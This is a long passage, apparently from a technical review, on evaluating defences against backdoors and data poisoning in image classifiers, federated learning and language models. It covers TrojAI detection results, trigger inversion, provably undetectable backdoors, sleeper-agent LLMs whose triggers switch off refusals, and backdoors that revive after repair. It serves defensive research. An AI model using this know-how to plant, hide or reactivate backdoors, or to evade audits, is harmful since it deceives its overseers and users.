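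DER can mislead because it gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR. Suppose one input in a thousand contains the trigger. Over 100,000 inputs, D makes about 34,500 more mistakes than C on ordinary images, while C lets through 40 more attacks. D is better only if one successful attack does more harm than about 860 ordinary mistakes. That could be true for a malware detector but is unlikely for a program that sorts holiday photos.

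Researchers do face such choices. *SAGE* (2026) compares its method for cleaning training data, also called SAGE, with other defences against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. One of those defences, FLARE, had the lowest ASR on three of the four attacks, but its clean accuracy was between 46% and 55%. SAGE had clean accuracy between 93% and 95% and ASRs of 13% to 46%. On the attack where SAGE did worst, a defence with 50% accuracy and an ASR of zero would have had a slightly higher DER than SAGE.

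DER is still in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses it as a "single number summary". It also runs its detector at the setting with the highest DER, so DER's equal weighting affects how the defence operates as well as its score.

DER also ignores gains in accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that three of the sixteen attacks in *BackdoorBench* come with a training schedule that never reduces the size of the weight adjustments. The resulting models are less accurate than they should be, and some defences raise their accuracy just by training them further. With one of these attacks, WaNet, three such defences raised the accuracy of the nearly clean twins by 1.84 points on average. After Xu and colleagues changed only the schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. DER counts the improvement as no loss, so a defence can appear to leave accuracy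 intact because the poisoned model was badly trained. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, recommends reporting how a defence changes accuracy when there is no backdoor, which would expose this problem.

One number can therefore rank defences for a particular use, provided that whoever does the ranking states how much accuracy is worth giving up. It can't replace the figures it is calculated from, because readers need clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy to apply their own limit or weights, and they can't recover those three figures from a DER of 0.82.

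### Damage that overall accuracy hides after a repair

Clean accuracy combines the accuracy on each class. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) studied how repairs affect each class. They poisoned image classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB with three kinds of trigger: a white square (BadNets), a slight warping of the image (WaNet) and a pattern that differs from image to image (Input-Aware). They then ran each of six repair methods three times, using a different random 5% of the training data as trusted clean examples in each run.

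Every repair method can work more or less aggressively, so Song and colleagues saved several versions of each repaired model. They picked the version with the highest overall accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%. They looked at individual classes only after making this choice, so they examined the models that an ordinary evaluation would have chosen.

For each class c they compared accuracy before and after the repair:

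R_c = accuracy on c after − accuracy on c before

D_c = max(0, −R_c)

R_c is the change in accuracy on class c, and D_c is the loss, which is zero if accuracy did not fall. The change in overall accuracy is the weighted average Σ w_c R_c, where w_c is the share of test images in class c. As with poisoning itself, this average can hide a class's loss because the class is small, which Song and colleagues call *dilution*, or because other classes gain, which they call *compensation*. If one of 100 equally large classes loses 52 points and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by 0.52 points.

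They summarise the losses with two figures. The *worst-class loss* is the largest D_c. It doesn't distinguish damage confined to one class from damage spread over several, since losses of 30, 0, 0 and 0 have the same maximum as 30, 28, 26 and 24. The *tail loss* therefore averages D_c over the worst-hit fifth of the classes (two in CIFAR-10 and twenty in CIFAR-100). The table gives some of their results, averaged over the repetitions.

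| Data and trigger | Repair method | ASR after | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Worst-class loss (points) | Tail loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 52.00 | 12.43 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 25.00 | 11.13 |
| GTSRB, Input-Aware | I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | 25.19 | 6.60 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | ANP | 2.27% | +2.20 | 16.67 | 4.32 |
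| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | Fine-pruning | 8.35% | +5.17 | 9.67 | 3.60 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | Fine-tuning | 9.83% | +0.93 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

ANP switches off neurons that are unusually sensitive to disturbance. On CIFAR-100 with the BadNets trigger, it cut the ASR from 88.93% to 5.73% and lowered overall accuracy by 1.91 points, a drop many developers would accept, but one class lost 52 points. The overall drop was small because it was averaged over all 100 classes and because gains in some classes offset losses in others. The twenty classes in the tail lost an average of 12.43 points, which alone would lower overall accuracy by 2.49 points, so the other classes must have added back at least 0.58 points.

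D3, which pushes the weights away from their backdoored values, cut the ASR to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but in each of the three repetitions some class lost between 24 and 26 points. I-BAU, the repair used in the road-sign example, finds changes to the input that fool the model and trains it to resist them. After that repair, the classifier's overall accuracy on German road signs rose slightly, but its accuracy on one kind of sign fell by 25 points.

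Checking only the class that the attacker was aiming for can miss the damage. That class suffered the 52-point loss, and ANP also hit it hardest when the trigger was WaNet. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of data, trigger and repair method, it was not the worst-hit class in any repetition. With WaNet on GTSRB, it lost nothing under any method, while other classes lost up to 16.39 points. Different repair methods also damaged different classes. When Song and colleagues listed the worst-hit classes for two methods, typically about a fifth of the classes that appeared on either list appeared on both.

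Giving every class equal weight doesn't solve the problem. The classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are already the same size, so the average stays the same. On GTSRB, where class sizes differ, equal weighting altered the change in accuracy by less than half a point on average. The same discrepancy appeared with two other target classes and two other network designs on CIFAR-100, although the losses varied considerably and were sometimes negligible. In a separate test with correctly labelled poison on CIFAR-10, one repair changed overall accuracy by 0.01 points and lowered accuracy on the worst class by only 1.47 points.

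The largest of 100 losses will be fairly large by chance, so the worst-class figures need some care. Each CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images. If a repair changes whether the model is right on 15 of them, at random in either direction, the change in the class's accuracy has a standard deviation of √15, or about 3.9 points. The largest loss among 100 classes will then usually be near 10 points. Noise could therefore explain the 9.67 points lost under fine-pruning, but not losses of 25 or 52 points.

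Song and colleagues also compared each repaired model only with the poisoned model it came from. Applying the same repair to a matched clean model would show how much each class's accuracy shifts when there is no backdoor to remove. Some of the gains may come from training the model still needed, since the Input-Aware model for CIFAR-100 started at 63.57%, lower than the other two poisoned models. Even then, the losses would still matter to someone who relies on the classes that got worse.

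## Can hidden behaviour be found when nobody knows the trigger?

A tester can compute the attack success rate (ASR) only for triggers they know, and random testing is very unlikely to find an unknown one. A carmaker that doesn't know about the sticker on the stop sign has to look for the backdoor in the model itself. The two main methods are *weight analysis*, which looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, and *trigger inversion*, which searches for a change to the input that forces the model to give one particular answer.

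### Weight analysis

Planting a backdoor changes some of a model's weights, and weight analysis tries to recognise the change without running the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes the usual procedure. The tester collects many models of the same kind, labels each as clean or backdoored, and computes summary figures for it, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in every layer. The figures can also include a layer's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions, or the curvature of the model's error, which measures how sharply the error rises when the weights change. The tester then trains an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to tell clean models from backdoored ones by these figures, and runs it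 on the suspect model.

Comparing the weights one by one is harder, because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. The 500th weight in one network may then not correspond to the 500th weight in the other. One TrojAI method avoids this problem by sorting the weights in each layer before comparing them.

Weight analysis is quick, but it works best on small models for which the tester has a reference set. Reese and colleagues explain that a network only just large enough for its task has little room for anything else, so a backdoor tends to stand out. A network much larger than its task requires can spread the backdoor over weights it hardly uses. (This is the spare capacity that Manoj and Blum proved a backdoor needs.)

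If an attacker fine-tuned a public model, the tester can subtract the public model's weights from the suspect model's and examine the difference. This is less useful for models trained from different random starting weights, because their weights differ everywhere and the backdoor is a small part of the difference.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the wrong answer. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, takes each class t in turn and looks for a mask m (which pixels to change) and a pattern Δ (what to change them to) that minimise

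Σ ℓ(f((1 − m)·xᵢ + m·Δ), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The sum runs over clean images xᵢ and is small if the model f assigns the altered images to class t. The last term, weighted by λ, grows with the area of the mask, so the search favours small changes. The search improves the mask and pattern step by step, using the model's gradients, which measure how the output changes with each pixel.

The tester then compares the masks. Making a clean classifier label every sign "speed limit" takes a large alteration, but a backdoored one needs only a small one, similar to the sticker. Suppose the masks for nine classes cover 62, 66, 70, 73, 75, 78, 81, 85 and 90 pixels, and the mask for "speed limit" covers 9. The median is 74, and the median distance from it is 7.5 pixels. The usual scale for outliers takes about 1.48 times that distance as one unit. The "speed limit" mask is 5.8 units below the median, and no other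 mask is more than 1.5 units away. Neural Cleanse treats anything beyond 2 units as suspicious.

This search assumes that the trigger is small and works on every image. The TrojAI testers built models to break both assumptions. Some of their triggers worked only on one class, so a tester would have to search every pair of true and false labels, which for 43 kinds of road sign means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Other triggers worked only in one position or colour, or tinted the whole picture like a photo filter, which no small patch can reproduce. The search is also likely to miss a backdoor with a low ASR, because it favours changes that work on nearly every input and may pass over one that works on only a tenth.

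Text makes the search harder still. Gradients give less guidance because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed by a small amount. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens also allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers.

### What the TrojAI programme tested

The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, covered the case where a customer receives a finished model without its training data. NIST and its partners built 19,264 test models, about half of them with backdoors, which the programme calls trojans. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams received some labelled models to learn from, then submitted detection programs that NIST ran on models it had withheld. The programs ran without network access or human help.

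Keeping the test models secret doesn't fully prevent overfitting, where a detector becomes tuned to one set of models and does worse on others. Teams could submit about every 12 hours and see their score each time, so they could gradually adapt their detectors to models they had never seen. One image round had 144 test models. A detector that guesses would get half of them right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so the best of 50 guessing detectors would get about 59%. To check for overfitting, NIST ran the detectors separately on a third set of models, the holdout.

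NIST first scored the detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a model is clean, the penalty is 2.3 for a detector that gives it a 90% chance of having a trojan and 6.9 for one that says 99.9%, though both have made the same mistake. Teams put a lot of effort into adjusting their probabilities, and some just avoided extreme values. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 on average, and the maximum is 1, for a perfect ranking.

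Small test sets make ROC-AUC unreliable. One language-model round had only 12 test models and no holdout. If half of the 12 had trojans, the ROC-AUC of a detector that guessed at random would have a standard deviation of 0.17, so a score of 0.7 would be weak evidence that a detector works.

Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. But detectors built for images often failed on text, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. Some early language-model trojans were also too easy to find. Given the word "mercury", one model would complete its trigger with "laboratory thermometer" because the phrase appeared so often in its training data. The testers later changed how they made the trojans.

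The programme also tested repair. Its main measure, *fidelity*, multiplies the share of the attack that the repair removes by the share of accuracy it keeps:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

For language models, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replaces accuracy. In a leaderboard from the language-model round, the best fidelity was 0.52, but the repaired models still had an average ASR of 66%. NIST's example program, a template for packaging submissions, had a fidelity of 0.45 and left an ASR of 76%. The entry that lowered the ASR most, to 40.5%, also lowered the MMLU score to 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options.

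The best entry's fidelity of 0.52 overstates how well it repaired the trojaned models. Its average attack success rate was 66%, so the formula gives it at most 0.34 on those models. The published scores would fit if the clean models in the test were counted as fully repaired. Under that scoring, a program that did nothing would have scored about 0.43.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a trojan completely without damaging the model, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They also conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

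### Trojans that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A model that often confuses two classes can look backdoored when it's only badly trained. Unpoisoned models also learn shortcuts from their data, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. Reese and colleagues call these *natural trojans*, because an attacker who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted trigger.

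The testers tried to reduce the confusion by making their models accurate and hard to fool with small changes to the input. Models in ordinary use are often less carefully made, so detectors would probably raise more false alarms on them. These models are also less likely to contain a planted trojan than the test models, half of which had one. If one model in a thousand contains a trojan, a detector that catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean models will raise about 55 false alarms for each trojan it finds.

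A matched clean model can help distinguish planted trojans from natural ones. If the same small patch fools both models, the weakness probably comes from the ordinary data or the training method. The carmaker still has to fix it, but has less reason to suspect the supplier.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better detectors may find more backdoors, but there are some that no practical detector can find, if certain assumptions from cryptography are correct. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Suppose a test D examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

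|P(D(clean model) = 1) − P(D(backdoored model) = 1)| ≈ 0

"Efficient" means the running time stays manageable as the model grows. However many models the test flags, it flags clean and backdoored ones at almost the same rate.

How far the proof applies depends on what the tester can see. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) summarises both cases. If the tester can only send the model inputs and read its answers, the attacker can make finding a valid trigger as hard as forging a digital signature, the kind of code that proves who sent a message. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid trigger, so no feasible number of queries will find one, whether by chance or by clever search. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which online banking already relies on. However, a tester who can read the weights will easily notice the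 part of the model that checks the signature.

For testers who can see the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues have proofs only for much simpler models. One is a network with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained. Detecting its backdoor would require solving a case of *sparse PCA*, the problem of deciding whether random-looking data vary slightly too much in one hidden direction that involves only a few of the variables. Researchers believe that no efficient method can do this when the extra variation is small enough. If they are right, the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who also has the training data. Eggen and colleagues add that this guarantee is weaker than cryptographers normally demand, because the tester's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero too slowly as the network grows.

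These theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but they don't show that the backdoors attackers usually plant are undetectable. They also apply only to detection, and Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that repair may be practical even where perfect detection isn't.

In May 2026, Eggen and colleagues extended the idea to ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer, two common image classifiers, which they trained on natural photographs and medical images. The attacks succeeded consistently and hardly changed clean accuracy. None of the five defences they tried, including Neural Cleanse, removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They argue that any network that separates two classes already has internal directions that lead from one to the other, and that an attacker can exploit these instead of adding anything new. If so, this kind of backdoor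 is close to a natural trojan that an attacker has strengthened.

But they showed only that detecting these backdoors amounts to telling apart two unknown distributions of weights, and conjectured that this is infeasible in practice. The failure of five defences supports the conjecture, though a new defence could still refute it. They also considered only customers who have no clean version of the model to compare with.

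### Comparing a language model with its original

People who download a fine-tuned language model can often compare it with the public model it was built from. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the original weights from the new ones, finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed them, and watches for inputs that activate those directions strongly. In tests on 13 backdoored models, it flagged between 44% and 100% of the triggered completions, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of ordinary ones. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or have the training data, but the method may detect the backdoor only when somebody uses it.

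Other comparisons can show what the fine-tuning was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave random text to models before and after narrow fine-tuning and compared their *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The differences on the first few tokens revealed the subject of the fine-tuning data. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026) that comparing individual neurons with those of the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Narrow fine-tuning is a favourable case, and an attacker who mixed the poison with plenty of ordinary training data would probably leave smaller differences.

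*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) describes a method that can work without the exact original model. The tester trains a reference model to match the suspect's activations on harmless text, then looks for the kinds of prompts on which the two still differ. One test used two Llama-2 models that other researchers had poisoned so that a random-looking string would make them answer any harmful request. The paper reports that the method could not recover the string, but the prompts with the largest differences were requests about cyberattacks, explosives, and chemical and biological weapons, at 4 to 6 standard deviations above normal. An auditor would learn that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals, but not how to trigger the backdoor.

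All these methods depend on a reference model that doesn't have the backdoor. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Souly and colleagues, the original public model has the backdoor too, and subtracting one model from the other removes the evidence.

### Searching for the trigger of a known behaviour

A tester may know which behaviour to worry about without knowing what triggers it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* (2026) that the search is hopeless if the tester doesn't know which behaviour to look for, because many harmless phrases also work like triggers. For instance, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, and a tester looking for any trigger at all would find thousands of such phrases.

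They therefore assumed that the defender knows the hidden behaviour and has the model's weights but not its training data. They fine-tuned a few hundred backdoored versions of six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the versions most relevant here, a trigger made the model stop refusing harmful requests.

Trying 12,000 random tokens one at a time, along with a list of likely triggers, showed that the planted trigger worked in most models. But many other tokens also worked, because the crude poisoning had weakened the models' refusals in general. In one model, Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger came only about halfway up the ranking, so a tester who didn't already know it couldn't have picked it out.

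Hughes and colleagues then tried GCG, a gradient search that builds a suffix to produce the unwanted behaviour. It found jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor, but never the planted trigger. A version that also used the model's internal "refusal direction" found stronger jailbreaks but no triggers. A third method measured the curvature of the model's response, on the theory that a planted trigger would disconnect the weights that carry out refusal more sharply than a jailbreak does. It recovered the trigger in 42% of cases. This is a real improvement, but the method scans single tokens, and finding a trigger phrase would mean searching far more combinations.

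It was easier to tell that something was wrong with the models than to find the backdoor. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, their accuracy ranged from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than that of cleanly fine-tuned models. On three other benchmarks, the differences were mostly near zero. The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, also concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

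When the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed string, such as any indication that the year is 2028, there is no exact phrase to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes inside the model that produce the known bad behaviour, then interpreted what those changes represent. They reconstructed the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Switching off a backdoor without finding the trigger

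Some defenders try to disable the backdoor without identifying the trigger. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which have been altered to stop refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on the download site Hugging Face have the word in their names. Abliteration itself changes a model's weights, so a difference from the original weights doesn't prove that anyone has added a backdoor.

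Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors with *steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to push them in a chosen direction. They derived one direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models. It worked no better than random directions, and no single push switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't have the trigger. Anthropic's questions may still be useful for *detecting* a backdoor, because a direction can reveal a behaviour without controlling it.

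They also found that steering can damage a model's written answers without lowering its score on multiple-choice benchmarks, where it only has to choose a letter. A developer who checks a repaired chatbot only with multiple-choice questions may therefore release one that no longer writes properly.

A defence that works on one backdoor may fail on another with the same trigger and effect. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared poison that has false labels with clean-label poison, whose labels are correct. They tested four existing defences and their own method, clamping, on Llama 3.1 8B, using three datasets and three kinds of trigger. The table shows the ASR that remained after each defence, averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and trigger.

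| Defence | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CRoW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| Clamping to the original model | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Clamping to a clean fine-tuned model | 3.5% | 5.1% |

(The undefended rates they give for this comparison seem to come partly from another model, Gemma, but that can't explain gaps of 60 points or more.)

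To find out why, they ran clean and poisoned models on clean and triggered text. Let g be the amount by which a model favours the attacker's label over the true one. The part of the shift that needs both the poisoned model and the trigger is

I = (g_PT − g_PC) − (g_CT − g_CC)

where the first letter stands for a poisoned or clean model and the second for triggered or clean text. With a phrase as the trigger and false labels, the total shift in Gemma was 18.7. The trigger accounted for 0.5 of this in the clean model, and the poisoned weights for almost nothing on clean text. The remaining 18.2 appeared only when the poisoned model met the trigger.

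Zeng and colleagues then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to examine the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. When the poison had false labels, 27 to 35 of these features became strongly active only when the poisoned model was given the trigger. With correct labels, only 10 to 16 did, and 23 to 26 were "mixed" features that also contributed to the model's normal behaviour. BEEAR and CRoW look for a separate backdoor component, so they have less to find when the poison has correct labels. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of backdoor differ in degree, and each uses both kinds of feature.

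Clamping resets suspicious features to the values they have in a reference model. It finds these features by comparing the inputs to be protected with a small clean set, so it doesn't require knowing the trigger or the attacker's label. However, Zeng and colleagues report results for the setting that gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) with minimal loss of accuracy. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure the ASR, and so can't choose the setting this way.

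## Why do defences look better in their own papers than in independent tests?

Researchers who invent a defence usually choose the datasets, attacks and settings for its first test. The TrojAI programme, which tested detectors on models it had withheld, was an exception. When other researchers have run many defences under the same conditions, most have done worse than their papers suggest. Some attacks have also done worse, so the cause isn't only that inventors favour their own defences.

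### What papers on defences leave out

*SoK*, the 2025 survey by Abad, Krček and colleagues, covers 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. These papers report the attack success rate (ASR) more often than any other measure, with about 65% of the AI conference papers and 80% of the security conference papers including it. Only about 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy, although a defence can lower the ASR just by ruining the model.

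Most of the papers also don't report how the defence affects clean models. Developers need to know this because most of the models they screen are probably clean, and any accuracy those models lose to the defence brings no benefit.

About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, while the rest assume a weaker attacker who is unaware of it. The test data are often easy as well. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The five defences that papers most often use for comparison all date from 2021 or earlier. Only about 5% of papers report running time.

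### Retests on harder data

Abad and colleagues tested 15 of the defences, because incomplete reporting doesn't prove that a defence fails. They used five attacks, four network designs and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K). Poison rates ranged from 0.5% to 20%, and some runs had no poison. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

On ImageNet-1K, nearly every defence either left the backdoor active or reduced accuracy to almost nothing, and three didn't finish within ten hours. The exception was Metasift, which sorts the training data before training begins. It kept the ASR at 1% or less and accuracy between about 66% and 80%. But on CIFAR-100, a smaller and easier dataset, models trained with Metasift were only about 12% accurate. A developer who had used CIFAR-100 to choose a defence would have rejected the only one that worked on ImageNet-1K.

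The table shows some of the CIFAR-100 results, averaged over attacks and network designs.

| Defence | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy at 5% poison | ASR at 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 82.2% | 87.9% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 62.2% | 22.0% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 61.8% | 20.5% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 38.6% | 25.9% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.2% | 47.5% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 2.8% | 17.4% |

BadExpert kept the models accurate and left the backdoor working. AIBD had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in the table, but its models were barely better than guessing even when nobody had attacked them. A paper that reported only ASR would have ranked AIBD first.

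The result for I-BAU is surprising because the same method slightly raised accuracy on German road signs in tests by Song and colleagues. The settings may partly explain the difference. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, and they concede that this probably made several defences look worse than they could be. Using the defaults is fair, since real defenders usually can't tune a defence by its ASR. But defenders can measure clean accuracy, and they would try other settings before deploying a model with 3.6% accuracy. The retests therefore show that published settings often don't work well on new data, but they are weaker evidence of what each method could achieve after careful tuning.

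Results also vary widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. PDB and NAD cut the ASR to 1% or less against simple added triggers on CIFAR-100, but did poorly against Narcissus, which leaves the labels correct. A defence built for difficult attacks can also fail against easy ones. One such defence, Compatibility Clustering, left an ASR of 93.8% against BadNets, the oldest attack in the set.

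Chance affects the results too. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half. Researchers who run such a test only once can publish a lucky result without knowing it.

Published results for language models don't always hold in other settings. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, retested attacks and defences under the same conditions. Attacks that edit a model's weights worked on earlier models but had less effect on modern open ones. Another attack plants a backdoor in one language that is meant to work in others. It failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, though this doesn't contradict the near-perfect success reported earlier, which was on larger models. Defences designed for one stage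 of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks on another.

### Federated attacks and defences under common conditions

In federated learning, the outcome also depends on how many participants are malicious and when the server picks them. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts 14 attacks and 17 defences on one test platform. In its main experiments, the attacker controls 10% of the participants, and the server picks participants at random in each round.

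Programming errors made some published attacks look stronger than they were. The code for A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger, allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became much weaker once Dao and colleagues corrected this. The code for 3DFed contained a faulty version of the defence that the attack was supposed to beat. The code for Neurotoxin used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it.

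In the distributed backdoor attack, each malicious participant plants only a piece of the trigger. The paper that introduced it found this more effective than having every attacker plant the whole trigger, but Dao and colleagues found the opposite. Under plain averaging on CIFAR-10, the distributed trigger had an ASR of 37.8%, compared with 58.2% for the whole trigger. On FEMNIST, a set of characters handwritten by 3,550 people, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%. The original experiment had assumed that the server always picks all the attackers in the same round. When Dao and colleagues restored that assumption, the distributed attack became stronger again. Each result may be right for its own threat model, but a server that picks participants at random is more realistic.

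How well a defence works depends just as much on the form of the attack. The next table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 for three backdoor attacks. In the first, malicious participants send poisoned updates whenever the server picks them, over 300 rounds. In the second, they act in a single round and scale up their updates. The third, IBA, works like the first but uses a trigger generated to suit the model. FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble each other, and RLR adjusts the learning rate for each model weight according to how far participants agree on whether to raise or lower it.

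| Aggregation rule | Repeated attack | Single scaled attack | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 100% |
| Norm bounding | 48.9% | 0.0% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100% | 100% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 0.0% | 60.8% |

The trimmed mean stops the single scaled attack almost completely, but does worse than plain averaging against the repeated attack. Krum does the reverse. It does badly against the scaled attack because the scaled updates lie far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum tends to pick one of them. An author could therefore make either rule look excellent or useless by choosing which attack to test.

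RLR seems to do best overall, but the figures for the repeated attack cover only the last 30 rounds, and ASR against it had reached 100% earlier in the attack. RLR also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. In training from scratch on FEMNIST without attackers, accuracy was 74.8% with plain averaging, 27.9% with RLR and 10.2% with FoolsGold.

The IBA column needs a comparison with a clean model, because Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers of this kind could fool the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before it was poisoned. Much of IBA's success is therefore evasion, which the server can't prevent by filtering out poisoned updates.

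Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a second benchmark, FLPoison. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 settings, and simple attacks often did the most damage. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 71.2% across the defences when there was no attack. It fell to 50.3% when malicious participants sent random noise, but only to 70.1% under ALIE, which hides its updates within the normal spread of the honest ones. On MNIST, however, ALIE lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6%. ALIE uses a formula to set how far it pushes the model, and Zhang and colleagues think this push is too small on CIFAR-10. Backdoors showed a similar pattern. Plain BadNets poisoning had an average ASR of 74.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.1% for AlterMin, which alternates between planting the backdoor and disguising the update.

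Several defences also fell short. FoolsGold is designed to stop data poisoning by colluding participants. On MNIST it reduced the average ASR from 76.7% to 47.9%, but accuracy fell from 89.6% to 49.9%, and on CIFAR-10 it crashed. FLTrust best protected accuracy from attacks on the model as a whole, but backdoors and other targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 still had an average ASR of 46.3%, compared with 57.9% under plain averaging.

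The two benchmarks give conflicting results for FLAME, a defence that groups updates by direction, discards the outliers and adds noise. In FLPoison it is among the best defences against backdoors, with an average ASR of 17.9% on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues measured 84.2% against the repeated attack, worse than plain averaging. Only 4.1% of the updates FLAME rejected were malicious. Rejecting updates at random would have done better, because at least one of the ten updates in each of these rounds was malicious.

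Differences between the experiments could explain this. FLPoison's average includes attacks that hardly work against any defence, which lowers the figure for every defence. Every participant in FLPoison also takes part in every round, so the malicious updates can always form a recognisable group, whereas a round in BackFed often has only one malicious update. Both benchmarks are valid, but a developer should rely on the one whose threat model is closer to the system they plan to run.

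### Backdoors that come back after repair

Even an independent measurement of ASR can mislead if testers make it only once, straight after a repair. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) tested how easily repaired models could relearn the same backdoor. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, three passes through the data raised the ASR to only 2.3% in models repaired by the paper's own method, but to 76.3% in models protected by an older defence, ABL.

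Two 2024 papers investigated the cause. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues briefly retrained repaired image classifiers on data that included a few poisoned examples. The backdoor quickly returned in the repaired models, whichever practical repair method had been used. For two of the best methods, the attack success rate (ASR) rose back to 82% and 85% on average. Clean models retrained the same way kept a low ASR, so the poisoned examples were too weak to plant a new backdoor, and the repaired models must have kept something of the old one.

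In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) compared neuron activity in backdoored and repaired models as they processed triggered images. The repaired models had an ASR near zero, but their backdoor-related neurons still showed activity resembling the backdoored model's, so the researchers concluded that the backdoors "lie dormant". Both papers also found that an attacker can sometimes revive a backdoor without changing the model's weights.

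Lasting repair seems possible, since one method in Min and colleagues' experiments did resist retraining. It trained the model on real triggered images with their correct labels, which a defender can do only if they already have the trigger.

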